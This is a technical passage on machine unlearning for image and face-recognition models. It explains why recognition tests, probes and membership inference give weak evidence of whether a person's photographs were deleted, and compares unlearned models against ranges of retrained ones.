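| MNIST, digit 3 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 87.2% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, cats | 83.8% | 85.1% | 0.0% | 65.8% |

The fair comparison is between the two refitted models, since refitting alone changed the original's score on Fashion-MNIST by more than 6 points. On the two simpler collections, a backbone trained without the class scored within about 2 points of one trained with it. Presumably the curves of a 3 also occur in other digits, so a network has to detect them anyway. The gap for cats was 19 points, so training on cats had taught the original model something useful that training on the other nine categories did not.

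The tester put the deleted data back in during refitting, since about 4,500 of the 45,000 labelled pictures used were cats. The refitted model was not recovering something the retrained backbone had learned about cats, because the backbone had never been trained on them.

Other experiments on the same collection produced quite different figures. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a linear probe on a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 category identified 77.4 per cent of that category's test pictures, compared with 94.0 per cent for the original model. In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues used a smaller network, All-CNN, and got 44.4 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for the original model.

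In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, the figure was lower when more classes were deleted. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 77.4 per cent with one class removed to 67.3 per cent with three. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 46.4 per cent with one removed to 30.4 per cent with twenty. One would expect this if the features come from the remaining classes, since each deletion leaves fewer of them to learn from.

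Removing one person out of 100,000 is a far smaller deletion than removing one category out of ten, so it should change the features even less. But the results of removing single categories from larger collections are mixed. The retrained model's probe scored higher than the original's on CIFAR-100, at 85.2 against 75.0 per cent, but 14 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. Some of this variation may be noise, because each category has few test pictures.

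### Measuring unlearned models against retrained ones

The retrained model's score varies so much that a probe result for an unlearned model means little by itself. It needs to be compared with results for retrained models with the same design, deleted class and probe.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of outputs alone, including accuracy, can show that a network has lost what it learned from deleted data. One can copy all the original model's features into the hidden layer of any other model and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The modified model gives exactly the same answers as before on every image, but a probe can recover anything from it that it could have recovered from the original model.

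Real methods can come close to this extreme. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 category to zero or almost zero while changing only the last layer. Even when the methods could change the whole network, many left the features largely intact. After SalUn, a probe correctly identified 92.6 per cent of images from the deleted category, compared with 77.4 per cent for the retrained model. After NegGrad+, which raises the model's error on the forget set while protecting its accuracy on the retain set, the probe identified 67.1 per cent, less than for the retrained model.

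Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared methods with a range of retrained models instead of a single one. For cats, refitting gave between 64.6 and 67.2 per cent across the five retrained models. A simplified version of SalUn gave 87.6 per cent, slightly more than the original. A projection edit, which removes the directions in which the deleted class's features differ most from those of other classes, gave 0.0 per cent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a result below the retrained models' range "over-unlearned", because the method has erased more than retraining would.

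Their MNIST results show how much the choice of probe matters. One of the 14 methods they tested deletes the output for the digit 3 and leaves the rest of the original model unchanged. Refitting gave 97.5 per cent for that model and between 94 and 96 per cent for the retrained ones, so this probe barely distinguished an untouched backbone from one that had never seen a 3.

A different probe uses a single linear map to translate a model's features into the original model's features, then counts how many 3s are classified correctly. It easily separated the untouched backbone, which scored 97.1 per cent, from the retrained models, which scored between 47 and 71 per cent. A method that forces many of the network's parameters to zero fell inside the retrained range on the refitting probe, at 94.9 per cent, but well outside it on the translation probe, at 86.3 per cent. None of the approximate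 methods fell inside the retrained range on every probe.

A probe's result also depends on which layer it tests. In the same experiment, after one projection edit, a probe found almost no trace of the deleted digit in the layer Bhattacharjee and colleagues had edited, but found it again in the next layer. They therefore recommend checking every layer.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared the arrangement of the features directly, without fitting a new classifier. They trained ten models on CIFAR-10 without one category and measured how similar their features were with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

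$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\, \lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

Each row of X holds one model's features for an image, and the same row of Y holds another model's features for the same image. The product $XX^{\top}$ is then a table of how similar the first model's features are for each pair of images, and $YY^{\top}$ is the same for the second model. CKA compares the two tables as cosine similarity compares two embeddings. It equals 1 when both tables have the same pattern of similarities.

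Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on images of the deleted category. All seven unlearning methods fell outside that range. To check the procedure, Yong and colleagues tested an extra retrained model the same way, and it fell inside the range.

A result outside the range shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but not necessarily that it has kept something from the deleted data. Yong and colleagues tested whether models had kept something by fine-tuning them on five images of the deleted category. They counted how many passes over those images (epochs) each model needed to identify at least 90 per cent of the category's test images. The table gives their results for retrained models and four of the unlearning methods, all of which had almost zero accuracy on the category before fine-tuning.

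| Model | Similarity to retrained models on the deleted category | Runs that relearned it | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other categories afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.78–0.84 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

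SSD and POUR-D show the clearest signs of leftover influence. They relearned the category faster than any retrained model and kept most of their accuracy on everything else. SCRUB relearned it even faster, but then got all the other categories wrong, as would happen if it had started putting all images into the deleted category. The Amnesiac model was the least like a retrained one but never relearned the category, so the difference looks more like damage than retained influence. These results are early, with only three runs per method.

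When a model's score falls within the range of scores from retrained models, Yong and colleagues conclude only that they detected no difference on that measure. They do not treat the score as proof of deletion.

### Should deletion go further than retraining?

Lee and colleagues think matching a retrained model is too modest a goal. Someone who asks a company to remove what its model has learned about them will see no difference if the model can still do the same things using what it learned from other data. Their method, ESC, removes the main directions of the deleted category's features, much as the projection edit does. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the probe's accuracy on the deleted category to 8.2 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent for the retrained model, with no loss of accuracy on the other categories. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* also treats a lower probe score as better, even when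 it is below the retrained model's.

Some people may well want this, but it is suppression. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a projection edit may change a model's predictions for people in the retain set who share attributes with the person deleted. If the woman shares most of her features with other people, removing those features also removes information the model uses for them.

Deletion has to be judged against a model retrained without the data, because that model's ability to separate the deleted class can only come from other data. An unlearned model's ability to separate the class counts as leftover influence only to the extent that it exceeds the range found in retrained models. In the cat experiment, SalUn's score of 87.6 per cent is evidence of incomplete deletion because retrained models reach only about 66 per cent. A company would have to retrain several models from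 scratch to find this range, but the purpose of approximate unlearning is to avoid retraining any.

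## Why is "does it still recognise this image?" a poor test of deletion?

People who ask a company to delete their photographs can't retrain its model to check the result, but they can often give the model one of the deleted photographs and see whether it still recognises them. This test is easy to run and understand, but a company can fail it after deleting everything or pass it after deleting nothing.

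A company that says it has deleted someone's data is claiming that those data no longer influence the model. But the model can recognise the person's image with or without those data, because it can learn correlated features from other people. Recognition alone therefore cannot show which data produced it.

Suppose the company retrains its model from scratch without the woman's forty photographs. If the new model does as well as the one Öztürk and colleagues tested on people outside its training set, it will still match about nine in ten pairs of her photographs. Each time, she will wrongly conclude that the company kept her data.

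Now suppose the company adds a rule that returns "no match" for any photograph that resembles her. The model passes her test, although none of its parameters have changed. The company even has to keep a template of her face for the rule to work.

Yang and Yeung (2026) used a similar trick in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* to see whether tests of unlearning would detect it. They taught small language models made-up facts, then lowered the models' scores for the correct answers by a fixed amount, without trying to remove the facts. In 12 of 45 trials, the altered model passed every test that used only its outputs.

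Less deliberate failures can also look like deletion. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, applied unlearning methods to vision-language models that had learned the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers reordered the answer options, the unlearned models still answered 25 per cent of the "forgotten" questions correctly, compared with 6 per cent for a model trained without those questions.

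Testing with the deleted photographs makes the test even weaker. Unlearning methods often train the model to fail on the forget set, and the model may learn to fail on only those images. Chew and colleagues found that accuracy could be lower on the images used for unlearning than on new images of the same subject. The gap was much larger when the researchers presented the subject in pictures than when they used only text. A model could therefore fail on all forty of the woman's deleted photographs and still recognise her in a new one.

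### What the formal definition requires

The usual formal definition of unlearning conflicts directly with the recognition test. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it as two inequalities that an unlearning algorithm must satisfy for every set M of possible models:

$$\Pr[A(R) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in M] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[U \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R) \in M] + \delta$$

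A(R) is the retrained reference, and U is the model the unlearning algorithm produces. ε and δ limit how far the two may differ. If both are zero, unlearning must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining does.

If δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. Let M be all the models that fail to match two particular photographs of the woman, and suppose that 9 per cent of retrained models fail. The inequalities then require between 8.1 and 9.9 per cent of unlearned models to fail, so 90 to 92 per cent must match her photographs. An algorithm whose models never matched them would violate the definition.

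### The memorisation score

To interpret the test, one needs to know how often the model would have recognised the image anyway. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built this into a definition of memorisation for classifiers:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The image is $x_i$ and its label is $y_i$. The first term is the probability that a model f, trained on the whole dataset D, gives the right label. The second is the same probability for a model trained on D without that image. For a face matcher, one can replace "gives the right label" with "matches the pair".

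Suppose models trained with one of the woman's photographs recognise her in it with probability 0.97, and models trained without it do so with probability 0.91. The score is 0.97 − 0.91 = 0.06. About 91 of every 97 successes would have happened without training on that photograph.

Triantafillou and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, a picture of a cat mislabelled "chair". A model trained on it can learn to answer "chair", but a model trained without it is very unlikely to give that answer, so the score is close to 1. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

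Feldman also points out that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training images and its accuracy on new ones. A company can therefore estimate the average without retraining. *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) bases an unlearning method on a similar idea. A model learns some features that all cats share, such as body shape, and others that are specific to particular pictures, such as an unusual fur pattern. The method tries to remove only the second kind, by lowering accuracy on the forget set to the original model's accuracy on images it never trained on. This target makes sense only if the forget set is similar to those unseen images and other images of the same category remain in the training data.

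*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that unlearning should not remove information that the forget set (the data to be deleted) shares with the remaining data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) warns that deliberately raising a model's error on the forget set may do more harm than good.

### Why one model and one image are not enough

A tester can learn little about a particular photograph from the average score, and little more from testing one model on one image, which gives a single yes-or-no result. Suppose the tester initially thinks it equally likely that the company trained the model with or without the photograph. If the model recognises the woman, the probability that the company used the photograph rises only from 50 per cent to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.91), or 51.6 per cent.

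A failure to recognise the photograph would be more informative. The model fails with probability 0.03 if the company kept the photograph and 0.09 if it deleted it, so the probability of deletion rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03), or 75 per cent. This holds only if the company did nothing else to make the model fail.

The test works much better when a model would rarely succeed without the person's data. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that CLIP's success rate at naming a celebrity was above 95 per cent when its training data included 75 named photographs of that person, and below 1.8 per cent when it included none. At those rates, a correct name would raise a tester's probability that the model was trained on such photographs from 50 per cent to at least 98 per cent. A correct face match is much weaker evidence, because a model can match a person's face well without having trained on their data.

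Testing more photographs on the same model would give a better estimate of how often it recognises the woman, but wouldn't show how often it would have recognised her without her data. To estimate that, the tester needs some models trained with her data and others trained without it. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91, the tester would need about 120 models of each kind just to make the difference of 0.06 twice its standard error.

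Scoring a whole dataset takes even more computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs to score 50,000 examples with a standard error below 0.1. They instead trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections. Each model was trained on a random 70 per cent of the data, so every image was in the training data of some models and absent from that of others. For each image, they compared the accuracy of the two groups. This gives a slightly different score, because each model trains on less data, but the same models can be used to score every image.

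About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or higher. These were mostly unusual or mislabelled pictures, while typical pictures scored low. Feldman's theory explains why. A dataset contains many rare kinds of image, some with only one example. A model cannot work out the label of such an image from the others, so it has to memorise the label, which improves accuracy if more images of that kind turn up later. By the same reasoning, an ordinary portrait of the woman probably has a low score, and a picture of her in stage make-up may have a high one. Testing the model on the portrait therefore gives weaker evidence about deletion than testing it on the stage picture.

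Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This shortcut failed completely to find the memorised images. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, so a company could not estimate these scores this way.

### One photograph or all of them

Feldman's score is for a single example, but the woman asked for forty photographs to be deleted, and adding up their separate scores would not give the effect of deleting them all. Suppose a classifier with an output for her name labels each photograph correctly with probability 0.97 when it trains on all forty, 0.96 when only that photograph is left out, and 0 when all forty are left out. Each photograph then has a score of only 0.01, because the classifier can still learn to recognise her from the other thirty-nine. The scores add up to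 0.40, but deleting all forty photographs reduces the probability by 0.97.

The score for her request as a whole has to compare models trained on all forty photographs with models trained on none. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still gets the circles right because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain.

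They propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples, and keeping "unlearning" for removing the influence of every example of the same concept, listed or not. For the woman, untraining would cover the forty photographs she found, and unlearning would also cover any pictures of her that friends had uploaded. If the forty are the only pictures of her in the training set, both terms cover the same images.

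A deleted photograph can also affect how the model handles a different photograph. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of ImageNet images in which training on one image raised the chance of correctly classifying a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. A test on the deleted photograph alone could miss such an effect.

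### When similar people supply the answer

Bogen and colleagues give an example that involves personal facts instead of a face. A company retrains a language model without any data about one person, p0, but the training data still include people similar to p0. A user then gives the model some details about p0, such as age and address, and asks about p0's health. The model combines these details with what it learned from the data on similar people and reveals p0's health status.

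The answer may be correct and harmful, but it does not show that the company kept p0's records. If 70 per cent of people similar to p0 had a certain illness, a model that always attributed it to such people would be right about 70 per cent of the time. To find out whether p0's records affected the answer, one would have to ask the same question of models trained with and without them. The user also supplied part of the information, so changing the question could change the answer even if the model stayed the same.

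The example shows why Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression. They note that the two can conflict, because a filter that blocks information about a person may need to store that information to detect it. Retraining may be enough if p0 objects to the company's use of the records, but it may not help at all if p0 wants nobody to learn about the illness.

### Different data can produce the same model

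Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither a model's outputs nor even a complete copy of its parameters can show which data produced the model.

The argument depends on how neural networks train. At each step, the training program takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, works out how each would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Different minibatches can produce the same average change. If two photographs would change a parameter by 1 and 5, and two others would change it by 2 and 4, the average is 3 in both cases, so the parameter ends up with the same value whichever pair is used.

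A dishonest company could exploit this. Suppose it logs the minibatch it used at each training step and the resulting parameters. To fake the deletion of an image, it replaces every minibatch in the log that contains the image with one that doesn't but has almost the same effect on the parameters. An auditor who repeats the steps in the altered log will get nearly the same parameters, although the company has not retrained the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

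They tried it on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For a step that had used a certain image, they drew random minibatches from the other images and kept the one whose result was closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting parameters and the original ones was about one millionth. Larger minibatches gave closer matches, as their theory predicts, because averages over more examples vary less. Even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below one ten-thousandth.

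If training with an image and training without it can produce the same model, the model alone cannot show whether the company deleted the image. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of algorithms. A company can claim that it ran a procedure that removes an image's influence, but it needs to let outsiders check this.

Later work casts doubt on how practical forging is. Auditors have to allow for small differences when they repeat a calculation, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences and found that existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set a strict enough limit would catch those forgeries. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*,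 prove that, under certain assumptions, the examples that could stand in for a given one make up a vanishingly small share of all possible examples, so a forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect.

These replies help an auditor who has the full training log, but not the woman, who has only a photograph and the model's answer. They also don't change the main conclusion, because checking the training log means checking the procedure.

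Thudi and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods. It does undermine definitions that only require an unlearned model's parameters to be close to those of some retrained model. But the definition with ε and δ already treats unlearning as a property of algorithms, because it compares how often unlearning and retraining produce each possible model and holds the training algorithm fixed, including how it picks minibatches.

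### Comparing with many retrained models

The best reply to the objection is to keep the recognition test but add a comparison with models retrained without the woman's photographs. The company would train many such models and check whether the unlearned model recognises her about as often as they do. This supplies the second term in Feldman's formula and, in principle, answers the objection.

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of computation needed to retrain so many models. The comparison is more practical for researchers who are choosing between methods. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which the organisers scored entries from nearly 1,200 teams against a formal definition of unlearning. The ranking of the leading methods stayed the same under several variations of the scoring, which suggests that versions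 requiring less computation can be good enough for ranking. But a method's high ranking does not show that a company carried out one person's deletion correctly.

Retrained models also differ from one another. Yang and Yeung retrained their language models several times without the made-up facts and compared how probable each model found those facts. For nine facts in ten, the probabilities from two retrainings differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 (0.93 nats). They therefore call a single retrained model "one realization of retraining, not a unique counterfactual". Chance also affects the original model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning results typically varied more when researchers repeated the original training than when they repeated only the unlearning step. A fair comparison may therefore need several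 original and several retrained models.

Yong and colleagues allow for this variation by resampling their ten retrained models 10,000 times and calculating a new range each time. They report a difference only if the unlearned model falls outside the range in at least 95 per cent of the resamples. If it falls outside in 5 per cent or fewer, they report no sign of a difference. They call anything in between inconclusive.

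Without this kind of calibration, a test can reject a properly retrained model. Yang and Yeung tried fixed pass marks for forgetting the deleted facts, keeping the others and behaving normally after relearning. Their own retrained reference model passed in only 1 of 45 trials. Even the original model could not meet the pass marks on the facts it was supposed to keep.

The result also depends on how the test questions are worded. When Yang and Yeung compared unlearned models with the reference using the exact wording from training, many looked adequate. When the questions were paraphrased, those models gave the deleted facts about 17 times as much probability as a model that had never learned them. For faces, this is a reason to compare models on photographs of the woman not used for training or unlearning.

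Depending on what it measures, a company could also report that unlearning moved a model closer to the retrained model or further from it. Khan and colleagues examined 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retained data. Compared with the original model, 132 of them were closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 were further from it in their internal activations.

### Whose data does the reference leave out?

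A company also has to decide which images count as the woman's before it can train a reference model without them. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover only pictures that show the person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. Each answer gives a different forget set and so a different retrained model, and an unlearned model might match one of these but not another.

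If the set of images chosen for deletion is too narrow, a model can still learn the same likeness from the images that remain. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training set contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. It can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, because the set includes personal photographs in which the character appears. Similarly, a reference model trained without the woman's own uploads might recognise her from her friends' pictures. According to *The Erasure Illusion* (2025), the forget set often only partly covers what people want removed, because similar information may exist elsewhere in the training data.

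Khan and colleagues also say that a model trained only on the retain set is "not a gold-standard oracle", partly because the retained data may contain information correlated with the forget set. They add that this reference model depends on one training recipe, and that the same data could produce other valid models.

MMBench, a set of questions about images, is an extreme case of overlap between the forget set (the data to be deleted) and the retain set (the data to be kept). It has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. If researchers choose the forget set at random, about half of its questions also appear in the retain set, so a model retrained only on the retain set still sees questions it was supposed to lack. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a subtler case in TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark. TOFU's forget and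 retain sets share patterns, so training on the retain set alone may teach a model something about the forget set.

How serious the objection is depends on where the correlation comes from. If copies of the woman's photographs remain in the retain set, the reference is wrong, because the company has not left out all her data. The reference is still right if the correlation arises because other people resemble her. It then recognises her partly because of that resemblance, and a fair test has to discount this kind of recognition. Correlated data from other people are a problem only if one assumes that the reference contains no information about her.

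### When recognition itself is the complaint

If the woman is afraid that a stranger will photograph her in the street and find her name, it hardly matters to her whether the system learned from her photographs or from other people's. "Does it still recognise me?" is then the right question, and she doesn't need a retrained model to answer it.

A person whose images were deleted needs a more careful test than checking one deleted photograph. The tester should use new pictures taken in different conditions, and should report the match threshold and the false-match rate. If the person is worried about someone finding their name, the tester should search a gallery instead of comparing two photographs.

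She wants suppression, meaning that the system no longer recognises her, and such a test checks for that. A system that still recognises her fails even if the company deleted everything, and a company could suppress recognition while keeping all forty of her photographs in the training set.

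## Can membership inference tell whether a person's images were used?

If the company won't show the woman its training data, the only evidence she can get is the model's output. The model may recognise her whether or not it trained on her photographs, so membership inference is used to look for small differences between a model's output for people in its training data and its output for everyone else.

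### One photograph or any photograph

An image-level test checks whether one particular photograph was in the training data, while a person-level test checks whether any photograph of that person was. Suppose the company deleted the woman's forty photographs but missed one that a friend had uploaded. The image-level test should then return "no" for all forty, but the person-level test should return "yes".

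A person needs the exact photograph to run an image-level test, and she may never have seen the ones the company collected. Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *User-Level Membership Inference Attack Against Metric Embedding Learning*, give the example of a surveillance camera whose operator keeps retraining a model on new footage, which nobody outside the company has.

Image-level tests also often flag pictures that merely resemble a training picture, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine an auditor who uses such a test in court to accuse a company. The company can discredit the auditor by running the same test on similar pictures it never used and showing how many the test flags. This matters less for a person-level test, because a picture that closely resembles one of the woman's usually shows her too.

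Some image-level tests also need access to the inside of the model. *Is my Data in your AI Model?* (2024) describes one called MINT, which was up to 90 per cent accurate on three face recognition systems. MINT trains a second network on the values that the model's inner layers compute for each picture, and a company's customers don't normally see those values.

### A person-level test

Li and colleagues based their test on what training does to embeddings. Training pulls each person's photographs into a tight cluster, and they found that new photographs of the same person also land closer together than photographs of people the model never trained on. In outline, a test of this kind works as follows:

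1. Collect several photographs of the person. They don't have to be ones the company used.
2. Run them through the model to get their embeddings.
3. Measure how tightly the embeddings cluster, for instance by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs.
4. Do the same for people known to be outside the training set, using the same number of photographs of the same kind.
5. Flag the person as a member if her cluster is tighter than nearly all of theirs.

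If three photographs of the woman have pairwise similarities of 0.72, 0.65 and 0.58, her average is 0.65. If only 5 of 100 outsiders score that high, her result is unusual for an outsider, which is some evidence that the model trained on her images.

To learn how to tell members of a training set from outsiders, Li and colleagues trained "shadow models" on similar data, so that they knew who was included. They tried the test on two collections of pedestrian photographs, each with 150 members and 150 outsiders. Using only new photographs of the members, the test classified 66.9 per cent of people correctly in one collection and 74.3 per cent in the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the exact training photographs, accuracy rose to 91.7 per cent in the first collection but only 78.1 per cent in the second.

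People with more photographs in a training set are probably also easier to detect. In the second collection, the test caught 97 per cent of the members with the most training photographs and 76 per cent of those with the fewest.

In *FACE-AUDITOR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to systems that return only similarity scores, not embeddings. Their test was up to 99 per cent accurate on a simple type of face matcher. They found that models which represented faces better were harder to audit.

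### The trace fades as training sets grow

Öztürk and Marcel measured this on a much larger scale. They trained 180 face matchers, one for each combination of three network depths, three angular-margin losses, five training-set sizes and four training lengths. The training sets ranged from 1,000 people to all 205,990 in WebFace4M.

For each model, they compared up to 2,500 members with 2,500 people from WebFace4M whom they had left out at random. Both groups' photographs came from the same collection and went through the same processing, so any difference between the groups should come from training. (This was impossible for the models trained on everyone, since no outsiders were left.)

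They calculated four statistics for each person:

- **Pair similarity** is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the person's photographs.
- **Concentration** measures how strongly the embeddings point in one direction.
- **Penalised similarity** compares each photograph with the average of the person's others, after applying the margin that the training loss used.
- **Imitation loss** recreates the training loss, using people's average embeddings in place of the directions in the discarded classification head.

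The first two need only the embeddings. The other two also need the loss's scale and margin, which developers sometimes publish.

The formula for concentration shows why step 4 calls for equal numbers of photographs:

$$\hat{\kappa} = \frac{\bar{R}\,(d - \bar{R}^2)}{1 - \bar{R}^2}$$

Here d is 512, the number of dimensions in an embedding, and $\bar{R}$ is the length of the person's average embedding, which approaches 1 as the embeddings become more similar. Suppose a person's photographs have an average similarity of 0.6 between pairs. With five photographs, $\bar{R}^2$ is 0.68 and the concentration is about 1,320. With twenty, $\bar{R}^2$ is 0.62 and the concentration is about 1,060. A person with fewer photographs therefore looks more like a member, regardless of whether the model was trained on them. Öztürk and Marcel did not hold the number of photographs constant across their benchmarks,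 which they list as a limitation.

They summarised how well each statistic separates the two groups using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. If three members score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and three outsiders score 0.65, 0.45 and 0.40, the member scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairings, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

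After the longest training, the best single statistic had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 for every model trained on 1,000 people. For models trained on 100,000 people, it was between 0.64 and 0.73. A small neural network that combined all four statistics raised the AUC for these models to between 0.68 and 0.80. The table covers one type of model, a 100-layer network trained with the CosFace loss. The error rates in the table come from a separate verification test on people outside the training set.

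| People in training set | Equal error rate on unseen people | AUC, best single statistic | AUC, all four combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 34.2% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 16.4% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 5.0% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.71 | 0.80 |

As the training set grows, the model gets better at recognising strangers and membership gets harder to detect, probably for the same reason. A network trained on 1,000 people can reduce its loss by learning those particular faces, which does little to help it recognise anyone else. With 100,000 people, it has to learn features that work on almost any face, so each stranger's photographs also form a tight cluster.

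This is why recognition is poor evidence of membership. Models trained on the most people are the most likely to recognise the woman without her data, and they are also the models in which members and outsiders are hardest to tell apart.

Longer training made membership easier to detect. Going from 5 to 40 passes over the data raised the average AUC of pair similarity by 0.38 for models trained on 10,000 people but by only 0.16 for those trained on 100,000. The choice of loss function made little difference.

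The study used a single source of training data and did not test a model trained on millions of people, where the trace would probably be even weaker. The four statistics describe only the shape of each cluster, so Öztürk and Marcel treat their results as a lower bound on what someone could learn from the embeddings.

### Photographs that imitate membership

The test can give badly wrong results if the outsiders' photographs are harder to recognise than the members'. Öztürk and Marcel showed this with two sets of photographs of the same 500 people, none of whom were in the training data. One set had only frontal views and the other also had profiles. Including profiles made each person's photographs cluster less tightly, so these people looked even less like members.

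For models trained on 100,000 people, training alone produced an AUC of about 0.71, or 0.21 above guessing. Öztürk and Marcel calculated that adding profile views to the outsiders' photographs would raise this by another 0.26, to about 0.97. Lower image quality would raise it by 0.22. An auditor who picked the wrong comparison group could therefore report a nearly perfect test that mostly measured which way people were facing. Differences in age had a weak and inconsistent effect. Ethnic group had a small effect on three of the statistics and a larger one on the imitation loss.

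The test could be wrong in either direction, depending on which photographs the woman submits. If she submits ten portraits from one sitting, they will cluster tightly, and the test may class her as a member even if the company used none of her photographs. With a profile, a blurred party snapshot and a picture taken from across a street, it may class her as a non-member even if the company used all forty.

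### What a positive result means for one person

Even with well-matched photographs, the meaning of a positive result depends on what proportion of the people tested are members. Suppose 1,000 people apply to have a model tested, and 100 of them are in its training data. If the test flags 50 per cent of members and 20 per cent of outsiders, it flags 50 members and 180 outsiders. Only about 22 per cent of the people flagged are members, so most of those who accused the company on this evidence would be wrong.

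A negative result is not conclusive either. Of the 770 people the test does not flag, 50 are members, so a negative result lowers a person's probability of being a member from 10 to 6.5 per cent.

These rates are realistic for a large model. A test that flags 50 per cent of members and 20 per cent of outsiders has an AUC of about 0.72, if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. That is near the top of the range for a single statistic at 100,000 people.

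The auditor could set a stricter cut-off that flags only 1 per cent of outsiders. Under the same assumption, the test would then flag about 7 of the 100 members and 9 outsiders, so a flagged person would still be more likely to be an outsider. The test would also miss about 93 members.

If other evidence already gives the woman reason to think there is an even chance that the company used her photographs, a positive result at the original cut-off raises the probability to 71 per cent.

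### Asking a model for a name

The Identity Inference Attack is the naming test that Hintersdorf and colleagues ran on CLIP. The model picks from 1,000 candidate names for each of a person's photographs, and the tester repeats this with each of the 21 phrasings. If the name picked most often is correct under at least one phrasing, the tester concludes that the training data included pictures of the person with their name.

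This is stronger evidence than a match between two photographs, because a model can't learn the woman's name from other people's faces, however many it was trained on. Unless it has learned from some source that the name goes with her face, it can name her only by guessing.

In the controlled experiment with 75 named photographs per member, more than 95 per cent of members and less than 1.8 per cent of outsiders were flagged. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 applicants were members, as in the base-rate example, about 85 per cent of the people flagged would be members, compared with 22 per cent for the face-matching test.

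Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images. Outsiders were hard to find because all 507 celebrities on the researchers' first list were named in the captions. The final test used 144 members, each named fewer than 300 times, and 8 outsiders. The attack detected at least 69 per cent of the members and flagged none of the outsiders, but eight people are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 31 per cent, the attack would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

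They argue that false positives are very unlikely, because a model that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the person in one photograph correctly and a far smaller chance of doing so in many. This assumes that the guesses are independent, but all the photographs show the same face, so a model that guesses a name for one will probably guess the same name for the others. If the model settled on one random name for each face and phrasing, the chance of a false positive could be as high as 21 in 1,000, however many photographs the tester used.

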